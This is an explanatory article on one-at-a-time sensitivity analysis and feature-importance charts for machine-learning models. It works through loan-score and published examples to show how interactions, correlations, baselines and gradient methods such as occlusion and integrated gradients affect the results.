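# One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis of machine-learning models, and what it misses when features interact or are correlated

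## How changing one feature at a time produces an importance chart

One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis is a way to find out which inputs a model's output depends on. An analyst changes one input, holds the others at their original values, records how much the output changes, and repeats this for each input. Plotting the results as bars sorted by length produces an importance chart. The method is model-agnostic, meaning the analyst doesn't need to know how the model computes its output, so it works on anything that returns an output for a given input, from a spreadsheet formula to a neural network.

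Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, grew out of the statistics of designed experiments. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) dates its emergence to the 1970s and 1980s and lists uses in environmental modelling, engineering and economics. Machine learning, where a computer fits the model to data, developed largely apart from that field, and its researchers reinvented several of the same tools. They call the inputs features, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word.

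Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) describe changing one input at a time as the simplest and most common form of sensitivity analysis in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*. They reviewed 131 papers on real options, a branch of investment analysis that puts a price on managers' freedom to delay, expand or abandon a project. The papers relied heavily on one-at-a-time changes and very rarely used methods that vary all the inputs together.

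The chart can mislead for two reasons. Features may interact inside the model, so the effect of one depends on the value of another. Features may also be correlated in the data, so changing one alone produces a combination that rarely or never occurs. Many accounts of the method do not distinguish between these problems, though either can occur without the other.

### The procedure

Before touching the model, the analyst has some choices to make. One is the output to watch, such as a predicted price or the probability of a diagnosis. Another is the baseline, meaning the set of feature values from which to measure every change: a typical case, perhaps, or all zeros. Each feature also needs a size of change, such as ten per cent up or a jump from "no" to "yes". (On deep networks the change may be a vanishingly small step, which gives a gradient, or the blanking of part of an image, known as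 occlusion.) The rest is mechanical:

1. Query the model at the baseline and write down the output.
2. Change one feature by the chosen amount, leave the others alone, and query again.
3. Record the difference between the two outputs.
4. Put the feature back to its baseline value.
5. Repeat for each remaining feature, then sort the differences by size and draw them as bars.

The analysis resets each feature to its original value before changing the next one. Otherwise the changes would accumulate, and the last feature's bar would depend on all the earlier changes.

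Take a toy model of loan risk with three yes-or-no features. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment, x2 be 1 if the applicant has high debt, and x3 be 1 if the applicant's income is unstable. The model computes a score, with higher meaning riskier:

f = 2·x1 + x2 + 4·x2·x3

The baseline is an applicant with none of the three problems, (0,0,0), whose score is 0.

| Feature changed | x1, x2, x3 | Score | Length of bar |
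|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | |
| Recent missed payment | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| High debt | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unstable income | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The whole chart takes only four queries. A missed payment has the longest bar, at 2, and high debt has a bar of 1. Unstable income has no bar because x3 appears only in a product with x2, which stays at 0 when x3 changes.

Most features have more than two possible values, so the change can go in either direction. In *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, Qian and Mahdi (2020) use the model Y = X1² + X2·X3 + X4 with every input at 0.1, which gives an output of 0.12. They raise each input by 10% in turn and then lower it by 10%. Raising X4 to 0.11 increases the output to 0.13, a gain of 8.33%, and lowering it reduces the output by the same amount. Changing X1 moves the output by +1.75% and −1.58%, which differ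 in size because X1 is squared. X2 and X3 each move the output by 0.83% in either direction, so X4 ranks first in the chart by a wide margin.

A chart of two-sided bars like these is called a tornado diagram for its shape, with the longest bar at the top and the shortest at the bottom. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) tells business analysts to pick a low and a high value for each input by judgement, draw a horizontal bar between the two resulting outputs, sort the bars by length and mark the baseline output with a vertical line. Health economists draw the same chart for the cost-effectiveness of treatments, and the York Health Economics Consortium's glossary entry *Tornado diagram* (2016) describes the ends of each range as "plausible but extreme" values. In symbols, the bar for input i runs from f(X1, …, Xmin, …, Xn) to f(X1, …, Xmax, …, Xn), with only the i-th input changing.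 *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) uses this form to find which piece of evidence most affects confidence that a system is safe, setting each piece to 0 and then to 1.

The order of the bars depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the model. If Qian and Mahdi's baseline moves from 0.1 to 0.8, for instance, X1 overtakes X4. A 10% rise in X1 then raises the output by about 6.5%, against 3.8% for X4, because X1 is squared, so the output's slope with respect to X1 grows as X1 does, while its slope with respect to X4 stays constant. The width of the change can also reverse the order. If the baseline is 0.1 but the analyst knows X4 to within 1% and X1 only to within 50%, the bar for X4 shrinks to 0.83% on each side and the bar for X1 widens to span −6.25% to +10.4%. Both charts are valid, but equal percentages compare how steeply the output responds to each input, while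 realistic ranges also account for how much each input is likely to vary. Percentage changes don't work with the loan baseline, because 10% of zero is zero.

A tornado diagram also has only two points per input, which Kozlova and Yeomans point out is too few to detect a nonlinear relationship. A U-shaped relationship is the extreme case. If the output contains the term (x − 0.5)² and the analyst tries x = 0 and x = 1, the term equals 0.25 both times, so a bar drawn between the two values has no length, even though the term falls to 0 at x = 0.5. The usual remedy is a spider diagram, which plots the output as a line over several percentage changes in each input. This shows the curve, but every input has to change by the same percentages, which Kozlova and Yeomans think is rarely realistic.

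### Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model

The loan chart describes the model around a single point, the applicant with a clean record. Sensitivity analysts call this a local analysis, and Scholbeck and colleagues stress that it gives an input's influence for only one configuration. Machine-learning researchers use "local" in nearly the same way, for the explanation of one prediction. The baseline is then the data row of the person whose prediction is explained, so two applicants can get different charts from the same model. A global explanation, by contrast, describes the model's average behaviour over the whole data distribution (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*). A local chart is easy to mistake for a global one because both are ranked lists of bars.

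An analyst can extend the one-at-a-time change from one row to the whole model by repeating it on every row of the dataset. The most detailed way to present the result is to plot one curve per row. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced this as the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. For each row, the analyst varies the chosen feature across its range, holds the row's other values fixed, and plots the model's output.

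Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is the average of those curves. For a feature set to the value v in a dataset of N rows:

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(v, the other features of row i)

where the sum runs over all the rows. In the loan example, suppose the eight possible applicants are equally common. Setting x1 to 0 in every row gives an average score of 1.5, and setting it to 1 gives 3.5, so the partial dependence on a missed payment rises by 2. Each of the eight individual curves rises by 2 as well, from different starting heights. Parallel curves mean that the fitted model has no interaction involving that feature. If the model is a sum g(x1) + h(the rest), as Goldstein and colleagues show, then two rows can differ only by a constant, and the shape of the curve is the same for everyone.

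When the individual curves are not parallel, their average can hide most of a feature's effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome rises with feature X2 at a slope of 5 when a third feature is at least zero, and falls at the same rate when it is negative. Each case occurs about half the time. They fitted a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees. Its partial dependence on X2 was almost flat, while the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group. A model of Boston house prices showed a milder version of this. The average effect of the age of an area's homes was close to flat, but the individual curves, aligned at the lowest age, diverged by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas whose homes had more rooms than the median and to fall in the others.

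Permutation importance changes the quantity under observation from the model's output to its error. The analyst shuffles one feature's values across the dataset, so that each row gets a value belonging to some other row, leaves the remaining features alone, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and shuffled the inputs tree by tree. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, feed the exchanged values to the model as a whole, which makes the measure usable on any model. They also average over all pairs of different rows instead of relying on a single random shuffle. Their definition is a ratio:

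model reliance = (expected error with the feature switched) / (expected error with the original data)

A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. The ratio can fall below 1, for example if a model's prediction rises with a feature that actually lowers the outcome. Fisher and colleagues also allow a difference in place of the ratio. In the loan example, if the true risk equals the score exactly, the model makes no errors and the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. The difference is still defined. If half of a large group of applicants missed a payment, shuffling x1 gives about half the rows a wrong value. Each wrong value produces a squared error of 4, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to about 2.

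An error-based bar shows how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, while an output-based bar shows how much the feature affects the predictions, and the two can disagree completely. Molnar and colleagues generated 20 random features and a target unrelated to any of them, then trained a boosted-tree model, which found patterns in the noise. On fresh data, permutation importance rated all 20 features as irrelevant, since scrambling them could hardly spoil predictions that were already useless. The researchers also measured each feature's contribution to the predictions using Shapley values, which average that contribution over every order in which the features could be added, and found that the model used a number of the features. Both results are correct. The loan chart is output-based, so a long bar shows that the feature moves the score, but not whether the movement makes the score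 more accurate.

### Interaction and correlation

A model contains an interaction when the effect of one feature on its output depends on the value of another. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines this formally: a function contains an interaction among a set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those features. For two features, this means that f(x1, x2) cannot be written as g(x1) + h(x2). The standard example is a product such as x1·x2, but sin(x1 + x2) also contains an interaction, even though it doesn't multiply the features. A model that can be written as a sum of single-feature functions is called an additive model.

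Correlation is a property of the data, and here it means any statistical dependence between features, so that knowing one gives information about another. Pearson's correlation coefficient is narrower because it detects only straight-line relationships. If a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a second feature is its square, the coefficient is exactly 0, even though the first feature determines the second. Molnar and colleagues plot a similar case in which a test based on Pearson's coefficient detects no relationship, but a test for general dependence rejects independence.

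Two coin flips joined by AND give an interaction with no correlation. Let the model return 1 if both coins show heads and 0 otherwise. Turning the first coin from tails to heads changes the output by 1 when the second coin shows heads and by 0 when it shows tails, so the features interact. There is a quick numerical check for yes-or-no features:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For any sum g(x1) + h(x2), the terms cancel and the result is 0, while for AND it is 1. The coins are independent and all four combinations occur equally often, so every input the analyst tests is an ordinary case.

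Features can be correlated without interacting. For example, a linear model f = a + b might use two nearly identical features, an applicant's income according to a tax return (a) and according to payslips (b). Raising a by one unit raises the output by one unit whatever the value of b, so the features do not interact. But a and b almost always agree, so raising one while holding the other fixed describes an applicant whose records conflict, and the data may contain hardly any such applicants. The chart for this model has two equal bars. Another model, f = 2a, would give nearly the same prediction for every real applicant, but its chart would have one bar twice as long and one of zero length. Fisher and colleagues note more generally that many models may fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. A chart for one of these models therefore need not hold for the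 others.

An analyst can find an interaction by querying the model alone, and a correlation by examining the data alone. Some of the literature nonetheless calls both "interactions". *InstaSHAP* (2025) divides the interactions of correlated inputs into "synergistic" and "redundant" ones, so overlap between correlated features counts as a type of interaction. This is coherent in a framework that analyses the model and the data distribution together, but it is unhelpful for reading a one-at-a-time chart because the remedies differ. An interaction is a reason to change several features at once, while a correlation is a reason to check whether the changed input could plausibly occur.

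*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) measures the effects of feature interactions and dependencies separately. One of its examples predicts a student's exam points from whether they did the homework and whether they studied for at least ten hours, two habits that are statistically dependent but do not interact. Another example starts with the sum 4·X1 + 4·X2 and adds a pure interaction, an exclusive-or term that depends on whether exactly one of the two features equals 1 and averages to zero for any fixed value of either. Adding this term increases the variance that the features explain jointly by 3, but does not change the variance that each explains alone or the part that comes from their dependence.

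Correlation and interaction are not always separate in fitted models, which may be why people confuse them. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, warn that strongly correlated training data can produce spurious interactions. When two features carry nearly the same information, a combination of both can approximate a curved effect of one about as well, and the fitting procedure may settle on the combination. The model then contains a real interaction that the underlying relationship lacks. Molnar and colleagues list dependence and interaction as separate pitfalls but also connect them, saying that querying a model at feature combinations unlike its training data is especially likely to mislead when the model relies on interactions.

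## The case for changing one feature at a time

The first advantage of one-at-a-time analysis is that it is model-agnostic, meaning it needs only the outputs a model returns for chosen inputs. Two models that return the same outputs for the same queries get the same chart, even if one is a one-line formula and the other a deep network. An outsider can run the analysis on a credit-scoring system whose code is secret, as long as the system accepts queries.

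Some other ways of explaining a complex model replace it with a simpler one. Cortez and Embrechts, in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis* (2011), give the example of training a decision tree to imitate a neural network. People can read the tree, but it is an imperfect copy because it turns the network's smooth boundaries into steps. One-at-a-time analysis queries the original model instead. The analyst also doesn't have to accept a weaker model to get a readable one, a point that *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (2016) makes about inspecting inputs and outputs generally.

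The procedure also needs few queries. Changing each feature once takes n + 1 queries for n features, so 30 yes-or-no features need 31, while trying every combination would take more than a billion. No query depends on the result of another, so a computer can run them all at once. The saving hardly matters for a small decision tree, but it can determine which methods are possible for a simulation that takes hours per run. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) sorts methods by whether the analyst can run the model enough times to build an emulator, a fast approximation of the model.

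If the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, the difference in output that each bar shows must also come from the one feature that changed between the two queries. A language model that picks its words at random needs repeated queries or a fixed random seed. The comparison shows only how the feature affects the model's output. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that using a predictive model to infer the feature's effect on the real outcome requires further assumptions, such as a diagram of what causes what.

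Finally, people want to know what a model's output would have been if one value were different, and changing only that value shows them. In the loan example, an applicant with high debt and unstable income but no missed payment scores 5. With a stable income, the same applicant would score 1. That result is exactly right even though debt and income interact in the model. Because of the interaction, the four-point difference doesn't carry over to an applicant with low debt, for whom it would be zero.

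### Additive and linear models

For additive models the defence is much stronger, because the single changes account for everything the model does. Suppose the model is a constant plus one function per feature:

f(x) = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gn(xn)

Let b be the baseline and x the input with every feature changed. Changing only feature i moves the output by

Di = f(b1, …, xi, …, bn) − f(b) = gi(xi) − gi(bi)

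since all the other terms appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel. Changing every feature together moves the output by

f(x) − f(b) = [g1(x1) − g1(b1)] + … + [gn(xn) − gn(bn)] = D1 + … + Dn

The signed single-feature changes therefore add up exactly to the joint change. Conversely, if the single-feature changes from one baseline add up to the joint change for every possible x, then f(x) = f(b) + D1 + … + Dn. Each Di depends on only one feature, so the model is additive.

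The sum is exact from every baseline, but a bar can still depend on its own feature's baseline value, as it did for the squared input in Qian and Mahdi's model.

In a linear model this last dependence disappears too. Each function is a weight times the feature, so Di = wi·(xi − bi), which depends on the size of the step but not on the starting point. Equal steps therefore give the same chart from every baseline, so one local chart describes the whole model. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* also treats the linear model without interactions as the case where local analysis gives appropriate results.

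Whether a model is additive can depend on which output the analyst chooses. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, adds up feature contributions in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and then converts the total to a probability. Suppose the baseline probability is 50% and each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds. Changing either feature alone raises the probability to about 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points. Changing both raises it to about 98%, a gain of 48 points rather than the 76 expected from adding the separate gains. In log-odds, the separate changes of 2 add up exactly to the joint change of 4. An analyst who knows the model has this form can therefore make the chart exact by plotting log-odds.

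### From designed experiments to neural networks

Experimenters were changing one factor at a time, such as a temperature or a dose, and comparing the result with the previous trial before anyone applied the method to computer models. The statistician Ronald Fisher's factorial designs, which vary several factors within the same set of trials, became the preferred alternative, partly because they average out random error more efficiently.

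With two factors, a factorial design runs all four combinations of low and high values, and every trial contributes to the estimate of both effects. A one-at-a-time design needs only three trials, but it estimates each effect from a single pair of results, so the random error in each estimate has twice the variance. It would need six trials to match the factorial design's precision. This argument against one-at-a-time changes doesn't apply to a deterministic model, because the difference between two of its outputs has no random error.

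Researchers in experimental design, including Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage in 1947 and Cuthbert Daniel in 1973, identified conditions under which one-at-a-time plans can outperform designs that vary factors together. These conditions are that the experimenter can make only a few runs and mainly wants to improve the system, that the random error is small compared with the effects, and that the effects are additive. A trained model fully meets the condition on random error. It often doesn't meet the condition on the number of runs, because queries usually take little time and compute, and the analyst typically doesn't know whether its effects are additive.

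The method appealed to engineering risk analysts because their models have many inputs. A safety model of an industrial plant can contain hundreds of component failures and other parameters, which analysts rank by changing one at a time. Risk achievement worth, for example, compares the plant's ordinary calculated risk with its risk when one component is certain to have failed. Risk reduction worth makes the same comparison for a component that never fails.

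Neural-network researchers took up the idea around 1990, at first to decide which inputs to discard. Cortez and Embrechts trace it to a 1990 paper by Ruck, Rogers and Kabrisky on selecting features for a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. In 1996 the ecologist Sovan Lek and colleagues published the profile method, which varies one input across its range while holding all the others at their minimum, then repeats this with the others at their lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. This produces five curves per input, so an analyst can see whether the input's effect changes as the others rise together. Marcus Beck later wrote an open-source package for this kind of analysis and described it in *NeuralNetTools*.

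The method gradually came to be used to explain models, and accounts differ on who started this. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) credits Julian Olden, whose paper on illuminating neural networks appeared in 2002. Cortez and Embrechts point to a 2000 paper by Kewley, Embrechts and Breneman on designing pharmaceuticals. In 2020, Tunkiel, Sui and Wiktorski still called the literature on classical sensitivity analysis of machine-learning regression models sparse in *Data-driven sensitivity analysis of complex machine learning models*. They built a one-at-a-time method for models used in directional drilling, partly to find erratic behaviour in models that had overfitted or had too little training data.

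### What Cortez and Embrechts measured

Cortez and Embrechts tested the method on two functions for which they knew how much influence each input had. They generated 1,000 values for each of three inputs, x1, x2 and x3. In one function, x1 and x2 contribute separately, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and in the other they multiply, so they interact. In both, x1 has about 70% of the influence and x3 has none. The researchers trained neural networks to predict each function's value, and then to classify that value as low, middle or high.

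Their one-at-a-time analysis moved one input through six evenly spaced values, from its minimum to its maximum, while holding the others at their means, and recorded the range of the output. They converted the output range for each input into a share of the total and proposed plotting the shares as sorted bars. For comparison, they also varied all three inputs together over a grid of twelve values each, then averaged the outputs at each value of the input being studied.

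| Function and output | Shares of x1, x2, x3: one at a time | Shares of x1, x2, x3: all together |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, numeric value | 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 |
| Multiplicative, numeric value | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 |
| Additive, class | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 |
| Multiplicative, class | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Additive, class probabilities | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 |
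| Multiplicative, class probabilities | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 |

For numeric predictions, changing one feature at a time did as well as the method that needs more computation, even on the function with an interaction. For class predictions, it wrongly ranked x2 above x1. The error did not come from the networks, which predicted the classes with over 98% accuracy.

The additive function shows how this can happen. Its middle class covers only values from 0.65 to 0.75, and the baseline falls inside it. With six steps across the range that 1,000 such draws typically cover, the stronger input, x1, changes the output so much per step that it jumps from the low class straight to the high class. The weaker input, x2, changes the output less per step, so it also produces the middle class. The measure averages the range over the three classes, so x1 scores 2/3 and x2 scores 1, which gives the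 published shares of 0.4 and 0.6.

Varying all the inputs together corrected most of the rankings, but that analysis also used twelve values per input instead of six, so the improvement can't be attributed to joint variation alone. It also assigned a third of the importance to x3, which has no effect, on the multiplicative function with class outputs. The one-at-a-time analysis gave x3 a share of zero in every test.

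The joint analysis became impractical on real data. Cortez and Embrechts had a model that predicted experts' ratings of white wine from 11 chemical measurements, and testing every combination of six values per measurement would have taken 6^11 predictions, or about 363 million. Varying one measurement at a time over the same six values takes 66. They started with the one-at-a-time analysis, which ranked sulphates highest, and then varied sulphates together with each of the other inputs in turn. Alcohol and pH stood out in those pairs. Their longer 2013 article, *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining*, extended the work to five methods of sensitivity analysis and four types of model, including random forests.

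### Interpretable machine learning as sensitivity analysis

A broader defence is that most alternatives to changing one feature at a time are closely related to it. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpretable machine learning, the effort to explain trained models, is a form of sensitivity analysis that uses different terms. Its methods all relate a change in some input to a change in some output, which is the prediction for an individual prediction curve and the model's error for permutation importance. The inputs can also be settings of the training procedure. Researchers who change these settings step by step and track the model's performance call this "ablation analysis", which Scholbeck and colleagues find strikingly similar to one-factor-at-a-time methods.

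They also trace the mathematics behind partial dependence to a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, which sensitivity analysts used long before machine-learning researchers redeveloped it. They object partly to the lack of credit and partly to the wasted effort, since machine-learning researchers have neglected established practices such as screening inputs with a fast method before running a slower one.

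*Rule of Thumb* (2026) defines sensitivity analysis more narrowly, separating methods that measure how much the output changes from methods that measure how useful a feature is for prediction. It presents its own method as the only local explanation of the second kind, so Scholbeck and colleagues' broader view still largely holds for explanations of single predictions. The disagreement is mostly about error-based measures, which Scholbeck and colleagues count as sensitivity analysis because the error is also an output that responds to the features.

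One-at-a-time analysis may be the simplest member of a large and respected family of methods. But experts in these methods have criticized it, including Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni, who objected in 2010 that it leaves important areas of the input space unexplored.

### A chart for every model

The procedure works for any model in the sense that it always returns a chart, but the chart may be inadequate. In the loan example, the four queries returned scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0. A simpler model, g = 2·x1 + x2, returns the same four scores and so produces an identical chart. That chart describes g completely but misses the largest term in the original model. As a result, it doesn't show that an applicant with high debt and unstable income scores 5 under the original model and 1 under g.

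As the number of features grows, a one-at-a-time chart covers a smaller share of their possible combinations. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, of which the chart uses 11. The model could return anything for the other 1,013 without changing a single bar. The method works with any model because it uses only a few outputs, but this also means it can't distinguish between models that agree on those outputs. Repeating the analysis doesn't help, because a deterministic model produces the same bars each time. More elaborate methods also have limits, some of them set by impossibility theorems for feature attribution, but a one-at-a-time chart lacks even a measure of misfit like the leftover error in a regression.

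The analyst therefore needs another way to find out whether the model is additive. Users of Cortez's software package rminer have to make that judgement themselves. One-at-a-time analysis is the package's default. Its manual page, *Measure input importance (including sensitivity analysis) given a supervised data mining model*, describes the method as "very fast" and recommends a different one for users who need to detect interactions.

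## How the method is applied to deep networks

The input to a deep network may be a photograph encoded as over 150,000 numbers, or a prompt of many thousands of words. Few of these numbers or words matter much on their own, and most have no obvious baseline value. Researchers who apply one-at-a-time analysis to deep networks must therefore decide what counts as one feature, how far to change it and what to replace it with.

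One-at-a-time analyses of deep networks use either finite or infinitesimal changes to the input. To make a finite change, the analyst removes a piece of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, and runs the network again. An infinitesimal change is so small that only the slope of the output matters, and calculus can give that slope for every input number at once.

### Covering patches and deleting words

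In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They had trained the network on 1.3 million photographs to choose among 1,000 classes. In the test, called occlusion, they covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network again and recorded the probability of the correct class, then repeated this with the square in other positions. Plotting the probability for each position gives a heat map, which is an importance chart laid out in the shape of the image.

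In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's probability for "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. "Tennis ball" became the most probable class if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to the text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The heat map therefore depends on whether the analyst records the feature's activation or the classifier's output.

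The size of the square largely determines how many times the network must be run. The network's input was 224 × 224 pixels, so covering one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs, plus one for the original image. Squares of 16 × 16 pixels form a 14 × 14 grid and need only 196 runs, plus the original. Moving the square 8 pixels at a time, so that neighbouring positions overlap, takes 729 runs and gives a finer map.

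Single pixels would be a poor choice even with unlimited runs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Covering one removes almost no information, so most of the 50,176 bars would probably be close to zero. A patch can hide a whole eye or nose, but the analysis treats it as one feature. Its bar therefore includes any interactions among its 256 pixels and can't show which of them mattered. If a patch is too large, it hides the dog and the ball together, and its bar can't separate their effects.

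For text, the equivalent of covering a patch is erasing a word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means erasing the word hurts, as in their tables, the score is:

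importance = log P(label | text without the word) / log P(label | text) − 1

They averaged this over all the test examples containing the word. In their most accurate network, "masterpiece" scored 104. A fall in the label's probability from 99% to about 35% is enough to produce that score, because the logarithm of 99% is so close to zero. The measure therefore gives great weight to words in reviews that the network already classified confidently.

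Some scores were negative because the network did better without the word. In the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", erasing "skip" removed about 83% of the negative log-probability. The network apparently treated "skip" as a criticism, which it often is in film reviews but not in "skip work". A word's effect depends on the phrase around it, so a single word is often the wrong unit to erase. Li and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of words that, when removed together, would change the network's decision.

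### Gradients

Engineers train a deep network by back-propagation, which works backwards through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The same algorithm can compute how a small change in each input number would affect the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image classifiers.

They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its score for a class:

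S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each element of w is a slope, the limit of a one-at-a-time output change divided by the step size as the step shrinks to zero. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so estimating the slopes by changing one number at a time would take 150,529 runs. Back-propagation computes them all in one backward pass. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute slope among the three colours and plotted it as brightness in a "saliency map".

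"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether its maps of slopes were informative by using them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The winner had been trained to locate objects, whereas the paper's network had learned only from class labels. The slopes evidently carry information about where the object is, although a separate step that grouped pixels by colour helped to fill in its outline.

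Back-propagation is fast, but it needs access to the network's weights and the operations in every layer, so gradient saliency is not strictly model-agnostic. It also doesn't suit some types of model, such as decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

A network converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can change smoothly even though the word itself can't. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products gives an estimate of the effect of removing the word. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses this shortcut because it takes one forward and one backward pass, while deleting each of n words in turn takes n runs. In the paper's experiments, the shortcut selected the same words for removal as deleting each word in turn.

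### Saturation and integrated gradients

A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so it can miss a feature whose effect has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this problem, known as saturation, with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient chart gives x no importance, although x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0. A large enough finite change avoids this problem. Moving x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but moving it to 1.5 changes nothing.

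Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along the whole route from the baseline to the input. If x′ is the baseline and x the input, the attribution to feature i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from x′ to x. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

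A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With 20 points the example gives 0.9, and with 100 it gives 0.98, if the gradient at the corner, x = 1, is taken as zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum to within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The exact attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the analyst can check the approximation by adding up the computed attributions. If the total isn't close to f(x) − f(x′), the analyst needs more points.

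The loan score, f = 2·x1 + x2 + 4·x2·x3, shows how this differs from a one-at-a-time chart. Changing all three features from 0 to 1 raises the score by 7, but changing each one alone from the baseline raises it by 2, 1 and 0, a total of only 3. At the point (α, α, α) on the straight line, the slopes are 2, 1 + 4α and 4α. Their averages along the line are 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 7. The four points from the interaction are split equally between debt and unstable income. Each slope still measures the effect of changing a single feature, but all the features change together along the line. The line also passes through inputs that describe no applicant, such as half a missed payment.

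Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. The sensitivity axiom says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this in the saturation example. Implementation invariance says that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of alternatives. The counterexamples weaken the original argument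 for preferring integrated gradients, but completeness still holds.

### The choice of baseline

An image needs a value at every pixel, so removing a patch means replacing it with something else. Zeiler and Fergus filled the patch with grey. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later version by Zhou and colleagues that uses random pixel values. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) mentions blacking out superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar pixels.

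The replacement itself can affect the output. A plain square adds sharp edges and random values add texture, so a network may lose confidence partly because its training data contained no such images. Blurring the patch avoids hard edges but preserves its overall colour, so it may hardly affect a class that the network recognises by colour. The replacement may also resemble what it covers, as when a black square is placed over a black cat's fur, so that the image changes very little. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, a black pixel always receives an attribution of zero, however much the network relies on it, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline.

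Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. They add that a low score isn't enough. An adversarial image, which has tiny changes designed to fool the network, might look like a microscope and have an "elephant" score of zero, but using it as the baseline could bring its irrelevant features into the explanation. They want the baseline to contain no signal, as with a black image or pure noise, and prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures. Two years later, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still called the choice of baseline an open research question.

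With text, the analyst can delete the word, but this moves the later words forward and may make the sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing the word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word, keeps the other words in position, but this works as intended only if the network's training data included the symbol. Sundararajan and colleagues instead set the word's embedding to all zeros. The zero vector doesn't correspond to a real word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

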